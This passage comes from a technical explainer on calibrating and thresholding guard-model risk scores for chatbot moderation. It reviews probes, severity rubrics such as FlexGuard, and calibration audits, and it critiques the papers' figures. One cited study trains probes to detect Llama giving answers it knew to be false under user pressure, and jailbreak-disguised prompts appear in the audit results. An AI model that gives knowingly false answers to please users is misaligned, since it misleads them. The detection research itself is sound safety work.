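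Hu also asked every model to state its confidence on the same items, on a scale from 1 to 10. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six models. OLMo-2-7B's calibration error was 0.127 with token probabilities and 0.040 with stated confidence, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.368 to 0.189. But for all six models, token probabilities were better at ranking items by how likely the model was to be wrong. Hu sorted the items from most to least confident, calculated the error rate for larger and larger groups starting with the most confident items, and averaged those rates. A lower average is better because it means the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence items. Gemma's average was 0.082 with token probabilities and 0.097 with stated confidence, and OLMo's was 0.246 and 0.305.

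The coarse scale is probably part of the reason. With ten possible values and a million exchanges, the average value covers 100,000 exchanges, so a team with time to read only 1,000 can't use the score to choose among those in the top group. As a third signal, Hu had the model answer five times and counted how often the answers agreed. This ranked errors worse than token probabilities did for every model, and it takes five times as much compute.

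Both of Hu's main signals measure confidence in the verdict, so an operator has to convert them into a risk score. An "unsafe" verdict with confidence 0.9 becomes a risk of 0.9, and a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.9 becomes a risk of 0.1. Without this step, the most obviously harmless exchanges would go to the top of the queue along with the most obviously harmful ones.

### Reading internal activations

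A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state instead of its words. As the model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest kind of probe averages these lists over the text at one layer, multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

score = θ · ā

Here ā is the average activation and θ is the list of weights, which the developer fits on labelled examples. Logistic regression, the usual method, also converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A probe that reads the chatbot's own activations adds very little computation because the chatbot has already produced them, which makes such probes attractive as the first stage of a cascade. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through an API usually can't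 run a probe on it.

A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, called positive examples, and truly harmful exchanges may be very scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on between one and 150 positive examples to find out how few are enough. They compared using an equal number of negative examples with using every negative example available.

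In the first of two tasks, the probes read Gemma-2-9B's activations to tell spam emails from ordinary ones, with 1,750 negative examples available. In the second, they read Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations to detect when pressure from the user led it to give an answer it knew to be false, with 340 negatives. With one to ten positive examples, using all the negatives raised the five best probes' average area under the ROC curve (AUC) by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. At a 1% false positive rate, it raised recall by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUC gain almost vanished, but recall still rose by 1.5 points on spam and 4.1 on dishonesty.

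This is useful for an operator, who has plenty of benign traffic. But the extra negatives did not clearly help with unfamiliar material. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the probes trained on all the negatives had 3.1 points lower recall with few positives and 5.9 points lower with many.

They also had a language model, gpt-4o-mini, write additional spam from the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way worked best for the five best probes, and helped them about as much as doubling the number of real examples would have. Tripling worked best on average over all 13 designs tested. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, perhaps because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer positives.

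Developers of safety classifiers can't count on results as strong as the title suggests. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and neither task involves requests for harmful help. They also removed the emails that Gemma misjudged when asked directly, which are probably among the hardest. Their stricter measure allows false alarms on 1% of benign items, the same rate as threshold A in the running example.

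They also didn't test whether the scores work as probabilities, and there is reason to expect that the scores don't. For the linear probes, they weighted the examples so that the few positives counted as much in total as the many negatives. This helps a probe learn from rare examples, but it also makes the probe's output behave as if half of all items were positive. The score can still rank exchanges, but even if the probe were perfectly calibrated for a half-and-half mix, an exchange that it scored 0.5 would have only a 0.1% chance of being harmful in the running example's traffic.

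### Training on a severity rubric

All the scores so far start from a yes-or-no question. To get a number for severity, a developer has to define severity and train a model on that definition. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) sets out severity rubrics for 11 harmful topics and builds a guard model that predicts a severity level as well as a safe or unsafe label. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a score from 0 to 100.

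Ding and colleagues studied severity scores because operators draw the line between allowed and forbidden content in different places. For example, the social network X permits adults to post consensual sexual content if they label it, while some communities on Reddit forbid it. A guard model trained on one set of binary labels learns only one such line. With a severity score, each operator could move the line by changing the threshold. To test this idea, they built FlexBench, a benchmark with five tiers of severity and three regimes that differ in which tiers count as unsafe.

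| Tier | Score range | Strict regime | Moderate regime | Loose regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0–20 | safe | safe | safe |
| Low | 21–40 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Moderate | 41–60 | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| High | 61–80 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Extreme | 81–100 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

FlexBench contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs, all from existing public datasets. A language model drafted a category and a tier for each item. Human annotators then checked and corrected the drafts in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled disagreements.

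The rubric starts each item at the middle of its tier (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and adds or subtracts a few points for particular features. Some features concern probability more than severity. A prompt gains points if its intent is clear and loses points if its wording is vague. Many of the other features measure how explicit and complete the content is. In the violence category, an emotional outburst scores 25 to 30 and a step-by-step plan for a knife attack scores 90 to 100. A complete guide to illegally bypassing software restrictions can also score above 95, as can an attempt to get the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. These high-scoring items should not all have the same C_miss, so although the score orders items reasonably within one category, an operator who wants to compare categories has to supply C_miss separately.

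### How FlexGuard learned its scores

The public datasets that Ding and colleagues trained on have only binary safety labels, so they gave the rubric to a strong language model, the judge, and had it score every training item and explain its reasoning. They chose the judge by comparing three models with human annotators on 1,000 items. ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Pro agreed with the annotators most often, on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, while GPT-5 agreed on little more than half.

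The judge sometimes contradicted the dataset's own label. To prevent this, they squeezed the judge's score r′ into a range that depends on the label:

safe items: r = 0.4 × r′

unsafe items: r = 40 + 0.6 × r′

Safe items now lie between 0 and 40 and unsafe ones between 40 and 100. If the judge gives 90 to an item labeled safe, its score becomes 36. Ding and colleagues call this step calibration and report that it raised each judge's agreement with the human annotators by two to four percentage points.

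As printed, however, the formula changes every score, including those on which the judge and the label agreed. An unsafe item that the judge scored at 50, in the moderate tier, ends up at 70, in the high tier. No unsafe item can fall below 40, so the low tier (20 to 40), which was meant for mild violations, contains only disputed items that were labeled safe but that the judge scored above 50.

Training had two stages. First, the model (Qwen3-8B, an open model) learned to imitate the judge's explanations and the adjusted scores. Then it went through reinforcement learning, in which it answered each item eight times and learned to favour the answers with higher rewards. The reward has two parts. The model gets +1 for naming the right category of harm and −1 otherwise. For the score it gets

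2 − 4 × |r̂ − r| / max(r, 100 − r)

where r̂ is the model's score and r the target. The denominator is the largest possible error for that target, so this part runs from 2 for a perfect score to −2 for the worst one. With a target of 70, a score of 60 earns 1.43 and a score of 0 earns −2.

A reward of this kind favours the typical severity over the average. Suppose that 60% of the prompts with the same ambiguous wording have a target score of 10 and the other 40% have a target of 90. A model that can't tell them apart earns 0.58 on average by scoring them all 10, but only 0.29 by scoring them all 42, the mean. It therefore does best by scoring them all as benign, and the score doesn't reflect the 40% chance of extreme harm. Ding and colleagues did not examine how FlexGuard scores ambiguous items, but this would matter for cases like the laboratory request in the first table of this section.

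At deployment, an operator can choose the threshold in two ways. Rubric thresholding sets it at a tier boundary, which is 20 for the strict regime, 40 for the moderate one and 60 for the loose one. Calibrated thresholding tries every threshold on a small labelled validation set and keeps the one that performs best. The rescaling is a reason to prefer calibrated thresholding. The loose regime should allow moderate items, but an unsafe item stays below 60 after rescaling only if the judge had scored it below about 33.

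### FlexGuard's results

Ding and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The table gives F1 in percent for FlexGuard and some of its competitors. The first row, which is not from the paper, shows what a classifier that flags every item would score. Half of FlexBench is benign and the other four tiers are of equal size, so the share of unsafe items is 50%, 37.5% and 25% in the three regimes.

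| | Prompts, strict | Prompts, moderate | Prompts, loose | Responses, strict | Responses, moderate | Responses, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
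| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 81.2 | 73.7 |
| FlexGuard, rubric thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| FlexGuard, calibrated thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

FlexGuard has the best result in every column and the highest averages with calibrated thresholds, 81.78 on prompts and 80.29 on responses. The text of the February preprint puts FlexGuard 9.64% ahead of GPT-5 on responses, but GPT-5's average is 77.43, so the lead is 3.7%, or 2.9 percentage points.

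Some of the competitors also did poorly. For guard models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", Ding and colleagues computed p_unsafe with the formula above and chose a threshold for each regime on the validation set. Four of the resulting entries equal the value for flagging everything: LlamaGuard3 in the strict regime on both tasks, and WildGuard on responses in the strict and moderate regimes. WildGuard's match in the strict regime could be a coincidence, because its untuned verdicts also score 66.67 there, although they clearly don't flag everything. But in the moderate regime the untuned verdicts score 77.5 and the tuned version scores 54.5, so tuning lowered WildGuard's score by 23 points, and an operator who had checked the result would have rejected that threshold.

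GPT-5 and the other closed models had a different handicap. Ding and colleagues meant to give them separate instructions for each regime, but the printed instructions for prompts are identical in the strict and moderate regimes, and those for responses are identical in the moderate and loose regimes. With identical instructions, a model can't adapt to the change in policy.

The preprint also emphasizes how far other models' scores fall between regimes. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts drops from 83.0 in the strict regime to 67.1 in the loose one, a fall of 19.2%. Part of any such fall is arithmetic, because F1 depends on precision, which depends on the share of harmful items. A classifier with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both regimes would fall from 84.2 to 76.2 because the share of unsafe items halves. Qwen3Guard's fall is twice as large, so some of it reflects difficulty with the new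 boundary. FlexGuard's fall, from 84.0 to 78.3, is smaller than the hypothetical classifier's, which is good evidence that its scores separate the upper tiers.

It is less clear how much of FlexGuard's advantage would remain under a different definition of severity, because the same rubric produced the draft labels for FlexBench and the training scores for FlexGuard, while the other guard models learned other policies. On public benchmarks with their original binary labels, the advantage nearly disappears. On prompts, FlexGuard averages about 84.2 and BingoGuard 84.4. On responses, the preprint reports an average of 88.32 for FlexGuard and 87.59 for Qwen3Guard in its looser mode, but FlexGuard's six printed scores average 87.62. These results are still respectable for a model trained on two datasets. They suggest that FlexGuard's main contribution is its adjustable boundary, since it is no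 better than its rivals at telling safe from unsafe content in general.

### Where the improvement came from

Ding and colleagues also trained several reduced versions of the model. Here are their average F1 scores over the three regimes, with each version's lowest single-regime score in brackets.

| Version | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Binary labels only | 64.3 (59.5) | 64.6 (56.2) |
| Random scores consistent with the binary labels | 64.6 (51.9) | 58.5 (46.7) |
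| Judge's scores | 67.0 (73.1) | 75.3 (72.8) |
| Judge's scores, rescaled | 77.9 (72.3) | 77.7 (74.1) |
| Reinforcement learning with the category reward only | 69.7 (59.6) | 65.8 (56.4) |
| Full FlexGuard | 81.8 (78.3) | 80.3 (75.8) |

For the version in the second row, Ding and colleagues drew a random target for each item, usually around 20 for safe items and around 80 for unsafe ones. The model learned to produce a continuous score, but the score contained no information about severity beyond the binary label. This version did no better than binary training on prompts and worse on responses, so a finer scale doesn't help by itself. Replacing the random targets with the judge's scores raised the average on responses by almost 17 points.

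The third row contains an error, because the lowest of its three scores is higher than their average. If that lowest score, 73.1, is right, the average is at least 73.1, and rescaling added at most 4.7 points on prompts, not the 10.9 the table implies. It added 2.4 points on responses. The last two rows show that the reward for an accurate score was essential. With only the category reward, reinforcement learning left the model worse than it had been after imitating the rescaled scores.

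### A severity score is not a probability

Ding and colleagues describe FlexGuard's output as a calibrated risk score, meaning that it tracks severity. The term could easily lead an operator to read 80 as an 80% chance of harm, but neither the main text nor the appendix compares scores with observed frequencies of harm. The closest evidence is a test of the judge, whose scores had a rank correlation with the tiers chosen by human annotators of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses (1 would be a perfect match in order). That supports the order of the judge's scores but not their exact values, because halving every score would leave the rank correlation unchanged.

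The exact scores deserve little weight. In the preprint's worked example, FlexGuard gives 94 to a response that describes methods of torture, and shows the sum as 80 + 8 + 3 + 3. But the rubric's starting value for the extreme tier is 90, which would have brought the total to 104, above the scale's maximum. FlexGuard also generates its score as text, with some randomness in the choice of words, so the same exchange can get a different score if it is scored again.

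To use such a score in the cost rule, an operator would have to sample real exchanges at each score level, have people label them, and count how many are harmful. A score of 70 might mean a 30% chance of harm on one platform and 5% on another.

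## Measuring and correcting calibration

An operator tests calibration by counting how many exchanges at each score level are harmful. This requires held-out data, meaning labelled exchanges that were not used to train the classifier or choose its threshold. The operator groups exchanges with similar scores into bins, then compares the average predicted probability in each bin with the fraction of exchanges labelled harmful. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the classifier overestimates the probability of harm.

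The usual summary of the diagram is the expected calibration error (ECE). With N items in total and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where conf_b is the average confidence in bin b and acc_b is the share of verdicts in that bin that are correct. Suppose that 1,000 labelled exchanges fall into two bins.

| Items | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
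|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| 300 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The ECE is 0.12, so the stated confidence differs from the observed accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The confidence is too high in both bins here, but the ECE would be the same if it were too low by the same amounts, because the formula ignores the sign of the gap.

### Confidence in a verdict and probability of harm

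This example measures confidence in the verdict, which is the larger of p (the probability of harm) and 1 − p, as do most studies of guard models. Testing a risk score means checking instead whether about 90% of the exchanges with p near 0.9 are harmful. The formula is the same, except that the average p replaces confidence and the share of harmful exchanges replaces accuracy.

When harm is rare, a classifier's confidence can be well calibrated even though its harm scores are badly calibrated. Suppose the classifier in the running example gives p = 0.99 to each of the 10,790 exchanges above threshold A and p = 0.01 to all the others. Its confidence is then 0.99 on every exchange, and 98.98% of its verdicts are correct, so the ECE of its confidence is 0.0002. Yet only 7.4% of the exchanges scored 0.99 are harmful. This error barely affects the ECE because all million exchanges fall in one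 bin, and 989,010 of them are benign exchanges that the classifier correctly passed.

Papers do not always distinguish the calibration of a model's confidence from the calibration of its risk estimates. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents a guard model for text and images and reports an ECE of 4.3% for its "harmful probability", but its formula compares confidence with accuracy. *ProbGuard* (2026) does measure risk calibration, using a guard model that estimates from the first few tokens of a chatbot's answer how likely the answer is to turn out unsafe. The ECE compares this estimate with a target risk.

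### Bins, sample size and cancelling errors

The ECE also depends on how the operator draws the bins. Equal-width bins divide the scale evenly (0–0.1, 0.1–0.2 and so on), while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of items. Neither works very well for a risk score on the running example's traffic. Ten equal-width bins would put almost all of the million exchanges into the lowest bin. Ten equal-mass bins would hold 100,000 exchanges each, so the top bin would mix the 10,790 exchanges above threshold A with about 89,000 that scored below it. The choice matters much less on a balanced test set. Hu calculated the ECE both ways for six general-purpose models, and the results differed by at most 0.003.

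Small samples make the ECE too high. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains 20 items with a score of 0.8. By chance, the observed share will miss 0.8 by about 0.07 on average. Since the formula takes absolute values, these misses add up instead of cancelling. With 2,000 items in the bin, the average miss is about 0.007. A study that spreads a few dozen items over many bins will therefore find miscalibration even in a perfectly calibrated classifier.

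Pooling several datasets reduces this bias but lets real errors cancel within a bin, because overconfidence on one dataset can offset underconfidence on another. This probably happened with OLMo-2-7B in Hu's results. Its ECE is 0.127 when Hu pools all seven benchmarks, but the average of its separate benchmark ECEs is 0.172, and one of them is 0.446. For the other five models, the pooled and average ECEs differ by no more than about 0.005, so small samples alone are unlikely to explain OLMo's difference. An operator should calculate the ECE separately for each important kind of traffic, such as prompts in another language or requests about code.

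Class-conditional ECE is ECE calculated separately for harmful and benign items, and it shows which kind of mistake the classifier makes too confidently. Llama-3.1-8B has an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, because it flags most benign items with high confidence. OLMo has the opposite problem, with an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones. In real traffic, where nearly everything is benign, Llama's overall ECE would be close to 0.73 if the benign exchanges resembled those in the test.

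A calibrated score can have a high class-conditional ECE, so a high value does not by itself mean that the score needs correcting. Classifier 2 from the ten-exchange example is calibrated and scored every exchange 0.20, which makes it 80% confident that each one is benign. That prediction is right for all of the benign exchanges, where its class-conditional ECE is 0.2, and wrong for all of the harmful ones, where it is 0.8.

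### Brier score and log loss

Two other measures need no bins. If p_i is the probability of harm that the classifier gives to item i, and y_i is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one, then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

Lower is better for both. They measure how well a classifier separates harmful items from benign ones as well as how well it is calibrated, so a low value is harder to get by accident than a low ECE, but a high value does not show whether the cause is poor separation or poor calibration.

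Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a classifier gives a harmful exchange a 0.01 probability of being harmful, the exchange adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the log-loss sum. At a probability of one in a million, the Brier penalty rises only to 1.00, but the log-loss penalty triples to 13.8.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 guard models on seven datasets by all three measures. Some of the averages are below.

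| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |

Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high, so some of its mistakes must be extremely confident. If it was wrong on about an eighth of the items, as its Brier score suggests, its mistakes had an average log loss of about 13, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of one or two in a million. An operator who used such a score to decide what to review would never see those exchanges. For this reason, Lek and colleagues also count "overconfident errors", the share of all items that a model gets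 wrong with more than 90% confidence, which an operator can easily track.

LLaDA-Guard, which came first on every measure, is their own model. It hides parts of a text and tests how well it can restore the missing words, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The risk score reflects which assumption worked better. The model therefore has to consider the whole text and not just an alarming phrase, which may be why it is less often confidently wrong. Its lead over the runner-up is modest (0.095 for ECE and 0.35 for log loss), and no independent group has confirmed it yet. The conversion from score to probability also assumes that half of all items are harmful.

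### ECE when harm is rare

Like Classifier 2, a classifier that scores every exchange in the running example at the base rate of 0.001 has an ECE of zero but does not rank any exchange above another.

A low ECE can also hide large errors in the scores that matter most. Suppose that 500 of the million exchanges have a score of 0.95, that only half of these are harmful, and that all the other scores are correct. The ECE is then

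500 / 1,000,000 × |0.50 − 0.95| = 0.000225

which rounds to 0.000 in most tables. With the costs used earlier and a perfect reviewer, the operator should block an exchange with a 95% chance of being harmful but should send one with a 50% chance to review. So the operator takes the wrong action on all 500 exchanges, and 250 benign users a day get a refusal that a reviewer would have prevented.

The operator should therefore report the top bins separately: the number of exchanges, the average score, the share found to be harmful and the margin of error. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges from the whole day would include only about five of the 500, so it is better to draw extra samples from the top bins and weight each bin by its share of traffic when calculating the overall ECE. Labeling 100 of these 500 exchanges would be enough to put the harmful share at around 40% to 60%, which clearly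 rules out 95%. Bins near the cut-offs of the cost rule deserve the same care, because an error there changes the action, unlike mistaking 0.0001 for 0.0002.

Brier score and log loss are also tiny when harm is rare, so the operator should compare them with those of the constant score. Giving every exchange 0.001 yields a Brier score of 0.0010 and a log loss of 0.0079. Suppose a classifier instead gives 0.5 to the 1,000 exchanges above threshold B, half of which are harmful, and 0.0005 to the rest. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.00075, which is 25% lower, and its log loss is 0.0050, which is 37% lower. Both improvements come entirely from separating the risky exchanges from the rest.

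### The first audit of guard models

Liu and colleagues posted the first broad audit of guard models' calibration in 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets, measuring expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 equal-width bins, and found that every model was poorly calibrated. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. ECE varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, and the original Llama Guard's ranged from 9.0% to 68.1%. On WildGuard's own test prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

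Jailbreaks made calibration worse, especially for prompts. On prompts disguised by various attack methods, the six guard models that can judge prompts averaged an ECE of about 51%, compared with about 20% when the same six judged the responses. WildGuard had the best result on these prompts, with an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%.

Liu and colleagues take WildGuard's figures as a warning that a model can classify well and still give unreliable probabilities. However, its F1 and ECE are hard to reconcile. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21.5 points must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. Correcting this would then mean raising its confidence, whereas the overconfidence that the audit found elsewhere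 calls for lowering it.

The audit also grouped the responses to disguised prompts by the chatbot that wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala. But each group contained only 33 to 69 answers, spread over as many as 15 bins, so part of this variation is noise.

One cause of poor calibration on responses is that some guard models score a response partly on its prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced every response with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 assigned the blank an average probability of being safe of 62.9% after harmless prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones. Lek and colleagues found the same fault in newer models by pairing the same safe response with a harmless prompt and then with a harmful one. The share of safe responses that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the harmful prompts.

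ECE figures from different studies are not comparable, even for the same model. On the ToxicChat prompts, WildGuard's ECE is 19.8% in the audit and 8.0% in the tests by Lek and colleagues. An operator choosing between guard models should test them all on the same items with the same code.

### Safety-Flag

Hu's *Safety-Flag*, from July 2026, makes that kind of comparison. It tests 13 models on the same balanced set of roughly 1,400 items. Six of the models are general-purpose, four are dedicated guard models, and three serve as reference points. The items come from benchmarks that cover harmful answers, innocent questions that sound dangerous, everyday moral judgements, jailbreaks, a broad list of safety violations, offensive dialogue and subtle hostility towards groups. Hu also had two other language models relabel 150 items from six of the benchmarks. Their agreement with the original labels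 was 0.89 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the Aegis benchmark it was only 0.68 and 0.61, so some of the apparent errors there may be disputes about the label.

The general-purpose models gave an average confidence of 94% but were right 74% of the time. The last two columns of the table show the error rate on all items and the error rate on those that remain after the less confident half is set aside for human review.

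| Model | False positive rate | Share of harmful items missed | ECE | Error, all items | Error, confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
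| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama and OLMo err in opposite directions. Llama flagged every benign item among the moral judgements, while OLMo missed 94% of the harmful answers in the BeaverTails benchmark. OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B have almost identical ECEs, yet OLMo makes more than twice as many errors overall and more than five times as many in the more confident half of its predictions.

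Setting aside the less confident half of items for review lowered the error rate on the rest for every model, whereas setting aside a random half would have left it unchanged. The error rate fell most for Mistral (13.5 points) and least for OLMo (7.4 points), which often assigns high confidence to its mistakes. A real team could review far less than half of all traffic, but when Hu set aside only the least confident fifth, Gemma's error rate still fell from 17.3% to 12.6%.

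Hu compared the dedicated guard models with the general-purpose models on six of the benchmarks, excluding the moral judgements because guard models are not built for them.

| Model | False positive rate | Share of harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
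| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

The guard models raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated on average, but two of them missed far more harm. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and many of its misses fall outside that policy. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. Without the overlapping results, the guard models' average ECE is 0.13. Llama also raises the general-purpose models' average ECE considerably. Qwen2.5-32B has an ECE of about 0.14 on the same six benchmarks, which is better than Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma.

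### The cheapest model for a given base rate

Hu then asked which of the general-purpose models would cost least in use. The cost per item is

R = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × (share of harmful items missed)

where π is the base rate and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu's map gives the cheapest model for 15 combinations.

| | π = 1% | π = 5% | π = 10% | π = 25% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
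| λ = 1 | OLMo | OLMo | OLMo | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B |
| λ = 5 | OLMo | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B |
| λ = 10 | OLMo | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B | Qwen-32B | Gemma |

In the text, Hu recommends OLMo when the base rate is 5% or less, but at 5% the map supports this only when both errors are weighted equally. More seriously, the map omits the option of using no classifier. Flagging nothing has an expected loss of πλ per item, which is lower than OLMo's in all five cells where OLMo is the best model. At a base rate of 1% and λ = 10, for example, the expected loss is 0.10 for flagging nothing and 0.15 for OLMo. In the one cell where Gemma is the best model, flagging everything has a slightly lower expected loss (0.50 against 0.51). A model is worth using only in the nine cells where Qwen-32B is best.

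With the running example's base rate of 0.1% and a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging nothing gives an expected loss of 0.020 per exchange. All six general-purpose models and four guard models do worse than this, and the lowest loss among them is ShieldGemma's, at 0.048. These figures overstate the losses in ordinary traffic, which would produce fewer false alarms, because many of the benign test items were written to resemble violations. They also reflect a single threshold, which flags an exchange whenever "unsafe" is more likely than "safe". An operator who has kept the continuous scores can raise the threshold until blocking gives a lower expected loss than flagging nothing.

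Other limits of *Safety-Flag* affect how well its rankings apply elsewhere. Each benchmark has only about 200 items, all in English and each a single turn or a short exchange. Hu does not break the errors down by dialect or social group. Hu ran Qwen2.5-32B only once, with numerical precision that varied by benchmark, and therefore leaves it out of the formal ranking. Swapping the answer letters changed OLMo's results even more than Gemma's. On one benchmark, the share of immoral actions OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, while its false positive rate rose from 3% to 73%.

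### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct an overconfident score is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one number T, the temperature. If z is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, the corrected probability of harm is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

Temperature scaling with T = 1 leaves the scores unchanged. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves scores towards 0 or 1. The operator chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on one set of labelled data, then measures the expected calibration error (ECE) on another.

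Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 3.5 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 5.0 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 4.1 times |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 6.0 times |
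| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 2.8 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 3.2 times |

Dividing the logits by a single number can improve calibration this much because all six models are overconfident. When Gemma's logits differ by 10, its raw confidence is 0.99995, although it is right only 83% of the time overall. Dividing 10 by 6.2 gives 1.61, which lowers the confidence to 0.83.

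The formula also explains why Hu's correction did not change any verdict or the order of the items. Dividing z by a positive number never changes its sign, so an item with p above 0.5 stays above 0.5, and if one item has a larger z than another, it also has a larger z/T. Mistral has the best calibration of the six after scaling but still flags 40% of benign items.

However, the actions can change if the operator uses any cut-off other than 0.5. With Gemma's temperature, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.68. If the operator blocks every exchange that scores above 0.8 and sends those just below it to a reviewer, an exchange with this score would be reviewed instead of blocked. To keep blocking the same exchanges, the operator would have to convert the cut-off along with the scores.

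The reductions are probably smaller on unfamiliar data, since Hu fitted and tested each temperature on the same mix of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on the 450 prompts of XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets. This lowered a guard model's average ECE by at most 3.3 percentage points, and it raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%, presumably because MD-Judge was not already overconfident. A temperature fitted on 100 items from WildGuard's training data did better on WildGuard's test set than the one fitted on XSTest. A small labelled sample of the operator's own traffic is therefore more useful than a larger public dataset.

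### Corrections that can shift or reshape the score

Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, so it cannot correct some errors. In the example where the classifier gives 0.99 to every exchange above threshold A, only 7.4% of those exchanges are harmful, but no temperature can bring their score below 0.5.

Platt scaling can, because it adds an offset:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

The operator fits a and b on labelled data, again by minimising log loss. With a = 0.65 and b = −5.5, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.075 and a raw score of 0.01 becomes 0.0002, which are very nearly the true shares above and below threshold A. The order of the exchanges stays the same as long as a is positive. But verdicts at 0.5 do change, and in this case the classifier no longer flags anything at that threshold. (An offset of this kind can also correct a score for a new base rate.)

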